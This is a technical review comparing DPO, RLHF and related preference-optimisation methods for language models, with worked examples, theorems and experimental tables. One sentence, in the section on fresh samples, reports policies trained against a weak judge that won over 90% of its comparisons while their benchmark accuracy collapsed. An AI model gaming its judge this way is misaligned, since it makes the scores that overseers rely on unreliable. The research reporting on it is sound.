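A reward model scores a response after it is complete. A policy must choose the first token before the rest exists, so its preference for that token has to take account of everything that might follow. Suppose responses have two tokens and β is 1. The first token X adds 1 to the reward. After X, the reference policy is equally likely to choose a second token that adds 2 or one that adds nothing. A reward model can simply give X a weight of 1. The optimal policy has to treat X as worth

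$$1 + \log\!\left(\frac{e^{2} + e^{0}}{2}\right) \approx 2.43.$$

If the reference policy behaved differently after X, this number would change, although the reward would not. Swamy and colleagues make the same point more generally. Computing the optimal policy from a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, while recovering the reward from that policy takes only a logarithm. DPO adjusts the policy's own token scores, so it has to learn the policy directly, which is the more complicated of the two.

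Shi and colleagues build a two-token task in which DPO can need more data than training a reward model. The first token has *d* features, of which only *k* affect its reward, and both methods are given the second token's contribution. The reward model therefore has only *k* non-zero weights, but the policy may need all *d* because the reference policy can depend on every feature. With *n* comparisons, a reward model trained with a penalty on large weights has an error of order at most √(*k* log *d* / *n*), apart from minor factors. DPO's error is at least of order *d*/*n* in the worst case.

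DPO's error bound falls faster as *n* grows, so the reward model's bound is lower only while *n* is below about *d*²/(*k* log *d*). Because rewards in the task are bounded, an error of order *d*/*n* is meaningful only once *n* is at least comparable to *d*. With 10,000 features, of which 10 matter, both conditions hold from about 10,000 to 1.1 million comparisons, ignoring constant factors.

| Comparisons | Reward model's upper bound | DPO's lower bound |
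|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.030 | 0.100 |
| 1 million | 0.0096 | 0.0100 |
| 10 million | 0.0030 | 0.0010 |

In the last row, the theorem no longer separates the methods, but that doesn't mean DPO performs better. A stricter estimator, which allows the reward model only *k* non-zero weights, has a bound of order *k* log *d* / *n*, which would stay below *d*/*n* at any sample size. However, only the penalized version is computationally efficient.

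The error in these bounds is the mean squared difference between the estimated and true reward gaps on the training pairs, so the bounds don't cover accuracy on new responses or the quality of the final policy. The reward model's advantage comes from the penalty, without which it has the same guarantee as DPO, of order *d*/*n*. The result is consistent with the equivalence theorems because the penalty favours simple reward functions, so the two methods no longer solve the same optimisation problem.

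Developers don't normally impose such a penalty, but ordinary neural network training may tend to produce simple functions anyway. Swamy and colleagues prove a version of the equivalence for this case. If the first stage of RLHF is limited to a set of simple rewards, RLHF produces the same policy as direct training limited to policies that are optimal for those rewards. The proof again assumes that the policy class can represent the required policies. The researchers know of no practical way to restrict direct training like this, except to learn a reward first and then optimise it.

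### Three responses that make DPO worse than no training

In the example with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, DPO failed to improve the policy. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can also make the policy worse. The paper describes DPO as a projection that picks the policy in the class whose implicit reward best predicts people's choices, weighting each pair by its frequency in the data. These weights can determine which policy DPO picks unless the class contains the true reward, in which case they have no effect.

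Suppose the one-number policy is the same, but the rewards are 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, and nearly all the comparisons in the dataset are between A and C. B is the best response, so t should fall. But labellers prefer A to C 73% of the time, and DPO can match that only by raising t, which makes B less likely. The dataset has too few comparisons involving B to prevent this.

The average reward before training is 2.00. At t = 0.5 it falls to about 1.88, while an equal move in the other direction would raise it to about 2.20. The results for β = 2 are as follows.

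| | t | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between A and C | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 1.88 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | −0.21 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 2.08 |
| RLHF with an accurate reward model | −0.33 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 2.13 |

If the other two comparisons are equally common, DPO moves the policy in the wrong direction once more than about 65% of the data compares A with C. This can happen even when the labels are perfectly consistent with Bradley-Terry, and more data with the same mix only makes the wrong result more certain. Good coverage doesn't prevent it either, since the reference policy gives every response a one-in-three chance.

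This failure is worse than likelihood displacement because the best response becomes less likely while a worse one becomes more likely. In likelihood displacement, the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, but the rejected one usually falls further. Gopalan and colleagues also show that the failure occurs at the exact minimum of the loss, so a better optimiser wouldn't fix it.

RLHF avoids this failure only because its reward model can represent the rewards 2, 3 and 1 for A, B and C. A reward model with the same restriction as the policy would have to score one of A and B above C and the other equally far below it. Trained on the lopsided data, it would rank A highest, and reinforcement learning would then move t to 0.5, as the equivalence theorem implies.

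### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, keeps the DPO loss but adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. The offsets account for the parts of people's preferences that the policy can't express, so fitting those parts no longer distorts the policy. Without a constraint, the offsets could account for all the preferences and the policy would learn nothing, so AuxDPO allows only offsets that wouldn't change the policy RLHF would produce, at least for small changes from the reference policy.

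In the three-response example, the constraint means that A and B must have the same offset. A small change in t raises one of them exactly as much as it lowers the other, so an equal bonus for both gives no reason to move. The true rewards then split into two parts:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward from the policy | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Offset | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| True reward | 2 | 3 | 1 |

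This split fits every comparison exactly, so it no longer matters that most of the data compares A with C, as long as B also appears. The policy's part requires t = −0.5/β, which is −0.25 at β = 2, compared with −0.33 for RLHF. The two differ because AuxDPO's constraint is exact only for very small changes to the policy. Training changes the policy less when β is larger, and Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO approaches the RLHF solution as β grows.

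The tests covered models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was trained on the UltraFeedback preference dataset, and its accuracy was measured on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. In another, it was trained on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro's own questions, with the correct answer as the chosen response, and tested on held-out questions.

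| | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO's gain over DPO was larger when the training and test data differed. The gains are large for a change to the loss, but none of the tests included RLHF, so they don't show that AuxDPO reaches the policy RLHF would have found.

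### From three responses to a large network

In the three-response example, one number has to fit three kinds of comparison, and it can't fit them all. A large language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can't represent every reward function, but it usually has far more parameters than there are training pairs. Swamy and colleagues, for example, trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on about 93,000 pairs. A network of that size can probably match the preferences on nearly every training pair at once. How it treats all the other responses depends on how it generalises, which theorems about the best member of a class don't describe.

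This also casts some doubt on the explanation for AuxDPO's results, though the method may still work well, perhaps for a different reason. The constraint on the offsets involves one gradient for each training response, and each gradient has as many entries as the network has trainable parameters. If there are more parameters than responses and the gradients are linearly independent, which seems likely, only all-zero offsets satisfy the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues enforce the constraint only approximately, one batch at a time, and deliberately keep the offsets from shrinking to zero.

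The small examples should be a better guide when developers train only part of a network. LoRA, a common way to save memory, freezes the network and trains small matrices added to it. When Gopalan and colleagues trained only a small LoRA adapter or only the last layer, AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO, which fits the theory. Shi and colleagues also created weak classes by freezing layers. Their results agreed with their predictions when they froze the first half of GPT-2-large to weaken the policy, and when they froze most of the reward model to weaken the reward. When they weakened both, the two methods didn't produce the tie expected from matching classes, which the researchers attributed to a reward model that was too weak.

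Even in a fully trained network, the probabilities of different responses are linked, somewhat as those of A and B are here. This is why Razin and colleagues could make "Yes" more likely by training a model to prefer "No" to "Never". The network had enough parameters to avoid this, but gradient descent didn't reach that solution. For large models, then, the choice of method may depend less on what a network can represent than on what it learns from a limited set of pairs. Swamy and colleagues tested this by starting the reward model and the policy from the same network and training them on the same comparisons. In theory, online DPO and ordinary DPO should then perform about equally, but online DPO still did better.

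## Does a separate reward model judge better than the trained model itself?

After DPO training, a policy's implicit reward can score responses, as a separate reward model does. Developers can train both models on the same pairs, from the same starting model and with the same loss. The two then differ only in how they compute the score. The reward model computes it from the hidden state at the end of the response, while the implicit reward adds up the changes in each token's log-probability.

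If this difference has no effect, a reward model trained on the same pairs is redundant, as the information argument suggests. But if the reward model ranks new responses more accurately, RLHF and iterative DPO have an advantage even without new human judgements. Rafailov and colleagues left the question open when they introduced DPO and called for a fuller study.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pairs

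The usual test is how often a model scores the chosen response above the rejected one on pairs it hasn't seen, where guessing gets 50%. In 2024, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* applied this test to three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, each trained separately on three datasets. The table shows the average across the nine combinations.

| | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
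|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the training dataset | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| Pairs from five other datasets | 66.3% | 63.5% |

The reward model was ahead in about half of comparisons (52%) on familiar data, but in over 90% on unfamiliar data. The exceptions include the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. When the researchers trained it on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, the implicit reward scored 60.1% on the RewardBench test and the reward model scored 56.3%.

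The gap of about three points had a larger effect when the same Gemma model went through iterative DPO. Ordinary DPO gave a length-corrected win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9% when a separate reward model labelled the samples, and to 11.1% when the implicit reward did.

Separate reward models also scored higher in a comparison of newer public models. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 55.4%, while four separate reward models of similar size scored between 61.9% and 70.0%. However, the models were trained on different data, so the gap may not be due to how they compute the score.

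### An extra round without new information

Swamy and colleagues controlled for the data by training a DPO policy and a reward model on the same Reddit summarisation pairs, starting both from the same supervised model. They did this with three sizes of Pythia, an openly released family of models. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers ran DPO on the best and worst. They call this online DPO, but they collected samples for each prompt only once, so it was a single round of iterative DPO. Only the training pairs changed between the two DPO runs, while the optimiser, loss and other settings stayed the same.

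GPT-4o preferred the policies trained on fresh pairs. A round that started from the supervised model beat ordinary DPO with the same number of updates. A round that started from the DPO model used no new human judgements, and it also beat a second pass of DPO over the original pairs. The researchers had tuned ordinary DPO carefully, and it scored well above earlier published results, so a weak baseline probably doesn't explain the gap.

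Another explanation they tested is that extra samples make the optimisation easier even if they add no information, much as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier when it already has only one solution. They added prompts from the supervised training data, which nearly tripled the number of fresh pairs, but the win rate barely changed. That counts against this explanation, though the benefit could have levelled off before they added the extra prompts.

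The original pairs came from many different policies, so another explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data. To test this, the researchers replaced these pairs with ones written only by the supervised model and labelled by GPT-4o. A round starting from the supervised model now did no better than ordinary DPO. This isn't surprising, because the reward model was only relabelling the kind of text GPT-4o had already labelled. But a round starting from the DPO-trained policy still improved that policy.

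Finally, they compared the separate reward model and DPO's implicit reward with a version of the implicit reward that was trained without a reference policy and just adds up the tokens' log-probabilities. On held-out pairs, the separate reward model did best and DPO's implicit reward did worst. Scoring token by token therefore reduced accuracy, and including the reference policy reduced it further.

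The scorers ranked in the same order in best-of-N selection, where a model writes N responses and the scorer picks one. As N grew, the scorers that did better on held-out pairs also picked better summaries. Using DPO's implicit reward to choose among the DPO policy's samples could still improve on the policy's ordinary output, so the policy had learned more about quality than that output showed. The separate reward model was significantly better at choosing than the implicit reward.

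### Is judging simpler to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging well is often simpler to learn than writing well. A network that judges a summary may need to do little more than check it for the main points and for errors, while one that writes a summary must plan ahead, as the policy had to in the two-token example.

If training favours simple functions, a reward model can approximate people's preferences from relatively few pairs. RLHF then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while ordinary DPO has to search among all policies using the same pairs. On this view, the reward model makes the information in the pairs easier to use but doesn't add any.

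A reward model much smaller than the policy chose among samples about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging these summaries didn't need much capacity, though the test didn't measure how much capacity writing them needs.

If the hypothesis is right, a separate reward model should have no advantage on tasks where judging is as complicated as writing, and a clear advantage there would count strongly against it. The advantage should also grow on tasks that need long-range planning and vanish with unlimited data.

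Swamy and colleagues tried two ways of removing the difference in difficulty between judging a summary and writing one. First, they shortened the summaries to two words, which leaves almost nothing to plan. An extra round then raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point. Second, they replaced people's preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written one. A perfect judge would need the human-written summary for every post, and a model with that summary could copy it. The extra round gave no improvement, although a second pass of ordinary DPO helped slightly, which shows there was some room to improve.

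Both results match the prediction, but each has another possible explanation. The researchers sampled at a low temperature, which makes a model repeat its most likely answers, so 25 two-word summaries of a post may have included few distinct ones for the reward model to choose between. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model wasn't given the human-written summary it was supposed to compare against, so it may have judged too poorly to help.

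The prediction about data is harder to test. The researchers trained on increasing fractions of the preference dataset, and the gap between ordinary DPO and a round of fresh pairs stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. They infer that learning to write summaries directly would take far more pairs than the dataset contains. They may be right, but if so, a constant gap can't refute the hypothesis at any dataset size developers are likely to have.

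### Wording instead of meaning

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation: the implicit reward depends too much on the exact words in a response.

For example, suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and each possible answer is a single token. Suppose also that training on a preference for "Yes" over "No" changes only the network's last layer, raising the score of "Yes" by 1 and lowering the score of "No" by 1.

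| | Yes | Absolutely | No | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probability after | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

"Absolutely" means much the same as "Yes", but it has lost a third of its probability because training made "Yes" more likely in the same position. "Never" has also lost a third. The implicit reward depends only on the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, so it is the same for both. A separate reward model computes its score from the hidden state after the answer. Since hidden states largely reflect meaning, the state after "Absolutely" should resemble the one after "Yes", so raising the score for "Yes" should also raise the score for "Absolutely".

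Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for single-token responses and a network in which only the last layer is trained. On responses that never appeared in training, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50%, however long training lasts. The separate reward model can rank these responses correctly if the hidden states separate good responses from bad ones.

They also tested training with no layers frozen, on longer answers. They wrote four responses expressing agreement and four disagreement, and trained four small models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models were still perfect, while the implicit rewards were right about 2% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so training had made the implicit rewards rank the paraphrases backwards.

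With realistic data, the effect was weaker. The table shows average accuracy for six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat (UltraFeedback) | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same test pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
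| Maths (RewardMATH) | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row shows the largest gap. After training on one set of maths solutions, the implicit reward did little better than guessing on another. Razin and colleagues treat the difference between the two sets as a change of wording within the same subject. They explain the gap in the first row similarly, because new pairs from the same dataset express familiar kinds of content in different words.

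Surprisingly, the implicit reward did much better in the third row, where the subject changed. This result conflicts with *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, where the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was also trained on UltraFeedback. In that paper, the separate reward model scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, and the implicit reward scored 71.7%. Differences in models or tuning may explain the conflict. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for the implicit reward's success to future work, so it isn't safe to assume that a separate reward model always judges unfamiliar data better.

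### Where the two explanations conflict

Swamy and colleagues argue that an implicit reward is less accurate because learning it amounts to learning to generate responses. Razin and colleagues dispute this, since an implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed, and that probability can remain tiny. If a good response's probability rises from one in a billion to one in 50 million, the implicit reward can score it highly even though the policy still almost never generates it.

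An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles tested whether having to learn generation makes judging harder. These cycles are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be very hard in general. Both kinds of reward learned to tell correct routes from incorrect ones, with accuracy on new networks of 99.3% for the implicit reward and 98.0% for the separate reward model. The policy behind the implicit reward didn't produce a single correct route. If learning to judge depended on learning to generate, the implicit reward should have done much worse.

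This is strong evidence, at least on one artificial task, that the difficulty of writing doesn't explain the difference in *accuracy*. A separate reward model could still lead to better *policies*, and Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may explain part of the difference between DPO and RLHF. The cycle experiment can't settle that question. Reinforcement learning needs an occasional correct sample to reward, so a separate reward model probably wouldn't have helped this policy either.

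The explanations also differ in their predictions for very short answers. A one-token answer requires no planning, so Swamy and colleagues expect no advantage for a separate reward model. Razin and colleagues' proof covers one-token answers and allows a large advantage whenever the test answers use new tokens. The two-word experiment seems to favour Swamy and colleagues, but it measured the final policy's quality. A more direct test would measure how accurately both kinds of reward rank unfamiliar two-word summaries.

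An experiment by Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* fits both accounts. They replaced the labels in a preference dataset with random ones and trained both kinds of reward from the same 1.4-billion-parameter model. The implicit reward memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and its predictions on properly labelled pairs got worse. The separate reward model stayed near chance on both the random labels and the properly labelled pairs.

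Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the output layer, which has about 103 million parameters in the policy and 2,000 in the reward model. The rest of the network is the same size in both, so the result probably depends more on what each model learns easily than on what it could represent. As Razin and colleagues would expect, a score that depends on particular words is well suited to memorising particular responses. The result would also make sense if reward models tend to learn simple functions, since random labels have no simple pattern.

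Accuracy is also a limited guide to the quality of the final policy. In an experiment on dialogue data, *Ultra-DPO* (2026) found that DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference policy, but its win rate against the reference peaked and then fell. Early in training, before that decline, DPO had a higher win rate than RLHF at the same KL divergence. A better judge is therefore useful only if training can turn its judgements into better responses.

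### Distilling the reward model into DPO

If iterative methods work because of the reward model, developers might get the benefit without generating any new responses. Zhang and colleagues tried this with DP3O, a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's predictions. They first train a separate reward model on the original pairs and use it to estimate the probability that people would prefer the chosen response in each pair. They then train the policy to match a target between that probability and the original label.

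Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response an 80% chance of winning. Ordinary DPO would keep widening the margin between the two responses' implicit rewards. If the policy is instead trained to match the 80%, the ideal margin is 1.39, and training shrinks any larger margin. Giving the reward model's estimate and the original label equal weight raises the target to 90% and the ideal margin to 2.20. Unlike a single label, the new target can differ between a close call and a clear win.

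Zhang and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences. It labelled a pair of responses to each of about 4,700 dialogue prompts and later judged the trained policies. The policy and the learned reward model started from the same 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The learned reward model matched the true preference probabilities more closely than DPO's implicit reward did, and was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses. The table shows win rates averaged over comparisons with the supervised model's responses and with the dataset's chosen responses.

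| | Clean labels | 30% of labels flipped | 45% flipped | Training time, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

With clean labels, distillation recovered half of iterative DPO's gain over ordinary DPO and took 42% less time than the three rounds. Zhang and colleagues call the two methods comparable. That seems generous for a gap of nearly five points, although they report closer results on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Gains over ordinary DPO were smaller on larger models. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate rose from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 19.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

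They also ran iterative DPO with the implicit reward labelling fresh samples, and its win rate was 66.8%, 3.5 points above ordinary DPO. Switching to a separate reward model added another 5.9 points, and using that model's probabilities in place of hard labels raised the win rate further, to 74.3%. In this experiment, the separate reward model therefore improved the win rate more than the fresh samples did.

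The separate reward model may have had an advantage, because the true preferences came from a reward model of the same kind that followed Bradley-Terry exactly. In another test, the preferences came from a language model acting as judge. A learned reward model still predicted 82.4% of that model's choices, compared with 68.3% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained as a judge and 52.2% for the same Gemma model with only a prompt. That test didn't include the implicit reward, so it shows only that the reward model remained useful when its assumptions were wrong.

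Relying on a separate reward model is risky when the preference labels are noisy. With 45% of labels flipped, the pairs contained little reliable information, so the reward model became inaccurate. Iterative DPO turned the reward model's predictions into hard labels, trained on them over repeated rounds, and performed far worse than ordinary DPO. DP3O used the same kind of reward model but kept its probabilities, so uncertain predictions had less influence on the policy.

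## Does training on the model's own fresh outputs matter?

Iterative DPO with a separate reward model uses a better labeller than ordinary DPO does and trains on newer responses. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the labeller made more difference, but newer responses also helped. To measure the effect of freshness alone, researchers have to keep the labeller the same and vary only the age of the responses.

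There are also theoretical reasons to expect an effect. They depend on coverage, which is how well the training responses include those a good policy would produce. For DPO, the data may need to include bad responses too.

### Why covering the good responses isn't enough

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A and B are the usual answers, and C is a bad one that the reference policy gives one time in a million. If a developer draws 10,000 pairs from the reference policy, C has only about a 2% chance of appearing in the data. With β = 1, the last two policies in the table have the same DPO loss on comparisons of A with B.

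| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.000001 |
| Optimal policy | 0.73 | 0.27 | almost 0 |
| Bad policy with the same loss | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 |

The DPO loss depends only on how the odds of A against B have changed. Both policies make A 2.7 times as likely as B, so they have the same loss, even though the bad policy gives C, the worst answer, 90% of the time. In RLHF, C would make up 90% of that policy's samples, and each one would lose 13.7 points to the KL penalty. The penalty applies even if the reward model has never seen C. The reward model would have to score C about 14 points above B before RLHF gave C half the probability.

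Song and colleagues measure coverage by comparing each response's probability under a policy with its probability under the reference policy, and taking the largest ratio. That ratio is about 1.5 for the optimal policy here and 900,000 for the bad one. The dataset covers the optimal policy well, but DPO also needs examples of C to rule out the bad policy.

Their theorem for DPO says that its shortfall on the shared objective is at most of order

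$$C_{\text{all}}\,\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on responses from the reference policy, and $C_{\text{all}}$ is the largest coverage factor over all possible policies. They also show that some condition of this kind is necessary. If the reference policy never gives some response, a DPO policy can have almost perfect implicit rewards on everything in the data and still do infinitely badly on the objective. It only has to give A and B slightly too little probability. The remainder goes to C, and the KL divergence is infinite because C had no probability before.

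For RLHF, $C_{\text{all}}$ shrinks to $C_{\text{near}}$, the largest factor among policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. That limit exists because developers can keep the reward model's scores between two bounds, say −R and R. The reference policy's average score is at least −R and its KL penalty is zero, while no policy's average score can exceed R. A policy with a penalty above 2R would therefore do worse than the reference policy, so the optimal policy's KL divergence can't exceed 2R/β. The same argument doesn't apply to DPO because its implicit reward has no natural bound.

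How much this protects RLHF depends on β. With scores between −1 and 1, the limit on KL divergence is 2 at β = 1, so RLHF can't produce the bad policy, which has a KL divergence of 12.1. At β = 0.1, a more typical setting, the limit is 20 and no longer rules that policy out. Song and colleagues acknowledge that $C_{\text{near}}$ can be very large, and their guarantee isn't useful when it is.

DPO often works even though its condition, taken literally, looks nearly impossible to meet. There are so many possible responses that the reference policy must give some of them almost no probability, which makes $C_{\text{all}}$ extremely large. DPO probably works anyway because the network uses the same parameters for all responses, so it can learn about responses it has never seen.

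Song and colleagues illustrate this with three equally likely responses whose scores depend on two features. The best response has only the first feature, the worst has only the second, and the middling one has half of each. Suppose the data compare only the middling and worst responses. Training then raises the weight on the first feature and lowers the weight on the second. If each weight moves by 1, the middling response falls from 33% to 24% and the worst to 9%, while the best rises to 67% without ever appearing in the data. The middling response becomes less likely even though the data prefer it, which is likelihood displacement, but here the probability moves to a better response. This happens because the feature that training favors also belongs to the best response. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the features that training favored didn't lead to better responses.

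### HyPO: fresh samples without labels

In the A, B and C example, RLHF could correct the bad policy without new information about people's preferences, because it needed samples from the policy only to measure drift. Song and colleagues turned this idea into hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). HyPO trains on a fixed set of pairs with the DPO loss, but at each step it also samples responses from the current policy and uses them to estimate and penalise the KL divergence. It needs no labels for these samples and no reward model.

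On Reddit summaries, HyPO had a higher GPT-4 win rate than DPO, at 46.4% versus 42.2% for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and 50.5% versus 44.4% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. Its KL divergence from the reference model was lower, at 27.1 versus 44.9 for the smaller model and 49.0 versus 69.0 for the larger. HyPO also drifted less than DPO when training ran for five passes over the data instead of one. On general chat, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with only its last four layers trainable had a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO.

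These results show that fresh samples can help even without labels. Unlabeled samples probably don't account for all of RLHF's advantage, since HyPO's win rates on the summaries were still below published figures for PPO.

### How fresh judgements improve coverage

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study what happens when the true source of the preferences labels every new batch. They call their method on-policy DPO, but it works in rounds, so this reference calls it iterative DPO. They argue that coverage improves during training. If the best response starts at 1% probability and the first round raises it to 10%, the next batch will contain ten times as many examples of it. Those examples make the next update more accurate, which improves coverage again.

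The theorem covers policies whose scores are a weighted sum of known features. It assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy class contains the optimum. Let *C* measure how poorly the starting policy's samples cover the features that matter under the optimal policy. (Formally, *C* compares how much the features vary under the two policies, taking the worst case over policies as far from the optimum as the starting one.) Let ε be the acceptable error in the policy's weights.

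With *n* comparisons of responses from the starting policy, the error is of order √(*C*/*n*) in the worst case, so reaching ε takes about *C*/ε² comparisons. In on-policy DPO, each round needs a batch of about *C*, but every round shrinks the error by a constant factor, so the number of rounds grows only as ln(1/ε). The total is of order

$$C\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac{C}{\varepsilon^{2}}.$$

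At ε = 0.1, that is about 2.3*C* comparisons against 100*C*, ignoring constants. On-policy training also needs a minimum number of comparisons, of order 1/ε², that doesn't depend on *C*. If the starting policy already covers the optimum well, *C* is small, so this minimum dominates and the two approaches need similar amounts of data. On-policy training should therefore help most when good responses are rare at the start.

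The result depends on fresh, correct judgements. If the labeller is wrong, the policy converges to the labeller's preferences instead of people's. A reward model fitted once on the original comparisons doesn't provide fresh judgements. The *C*/ε² bound applies to every method that learns about preferences only from comparisons of the starting policy's responses, including ordinary RLHF if its reward model was fitted on those comparisons. The theorem therefore supports collecting new judgements over reusing old ones, but it doesn't support choosing RLHF over DPO.

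Training on fresh samples can harm a model if the judge is poor. When Oh and colleagues ran online DPO for harmlessness with a deliberately weak judge, some policies won over 90% of that judge's comparisons even though their benchmark accuracy had collapsed.

Kim and colleagues also show that well-chosen fixed data can provide much of the benefit of fresh sampling. They draw half of each batch from the current policy and half from a distribution designed in advance to be informative about every feature. This method reaches the target in two rounds, and the number of comparisons it needs no longer depends on *C*. Nobody can compute such a distribution exactly for a large language model, because the model's useful features aren't known beforehand and change during training. But the result suggests that fresh sampling is valuable mainly as a practical way to get good coverage.

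They tested the theory on Reddit summaries with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and a fixed reward model as the labeller. One policy trained for five rounds with new responses each time, while another made five passes over the data from the first round. The policy with new responses kept improving, but the other levelled off early and then got worse. New responses also meant more labelled pairs, but the extra data probably doesn't explain the gap, because Swamy and colleagues found that adding many more fresh pairs barely helped.

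The gap between fixed and fresh data was smaller in a chat experiment with Llama 3. The length-corrected win rate was 32.0% before training, 41.3% after three passes over fixed data, and 45.4% after three rounds of fresh data, so most of the improvement came without refreshing the data.

### Tang and colleagues' controlled comparison

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, which much of the later work on this question cites. They used the IPO loss for both, so that differences between PPO and DPO couldn't affect the result. Offline training used pairs from a fixed dataset, and online training used pairs sampled from the current policy.

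To know the "true" preferences, the researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter model on people's choices and used it in place of human judgement. They relabelled each original dataset with this model and trained the offline policy directly on the labels. For the online policy, they used the same labels to train a separate preference model, which then judged the fresh samples. This model had 770 million parameters, the same as the policies. Both policies therefore relied on the same set of labels. The researchers then used the 11-billion-parameter model to judge the final policies and plotted their win rates against the KL divergence from the starting model.

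The researchers compared online and offline training on four datasets: summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness, and conversations from Chatbot Arena. In both arms, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The online policies reached a higher peak on all four datasets and usually did better at the same KL divergence. The gap was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. The researchers tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline arm but only one configuration for the online arm, so poor tuning probably didn't put offline training at a disadvantage.

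They then saved every labelled pair from the online run and trained a new policy on those pairs. Keeping the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. When they shuffled the pairs, the new policy did little better than one trained on the ordinary offline data.

This is the strongest evidence in the study for freshness itself. The main comparison also gave the online arm a separate judge, and the implicit reward is often the worse judge. In the replay, both policies learned from the same judge's labels and had the same coverage over the whole run, so only the timing differed. The theorems about coverage describe the policy a method should reach after perfect optimisation, where the order of the data has no effect. In practice, a pair from late in the online run compares two responses that the starting policy would almost never write. Training on it early may greatly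 change the probabilities of those responses without improving what the policy produces.

When Tang and colleagues shuffled the recording only a little, performance stayed about the same, and it fell only after heavier shuffling. On the Chatbot Arena data, even the fully shuffled recording came close to the online result. The fully shuffled recording also matched online training when they replaced IPO with a loss that only trains the model to imitate the better response in each pair. This suggests that order matters most for losses that also lower the probability of the rejected response.

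Next they tested whether offline training just needed better examples. They generated pairs with the final online policy, which wrote much better responses than those in the original data, and had the 11-billion-parameter model label them. The policy trained on these pairs was slightly better than the starting model but far worse than the policy that had written them. IPO's theory predicts that the trained policy should be better than the one that supplied the data. But the theory assumes that the data include every possible response, and a highly trained policy writes only a narrow range.

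Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting model. A large difference in quality didn't help much by itself: pairs from an early and a late online policy did worse than pairs from the starting model and the early online policy. The original datasets were also hard to beat, because supervised fine-tuning had trained the starting model on those same responses. Developers who can sample only once should therefore probably sample from the model they are about to train, even if a better one is available.

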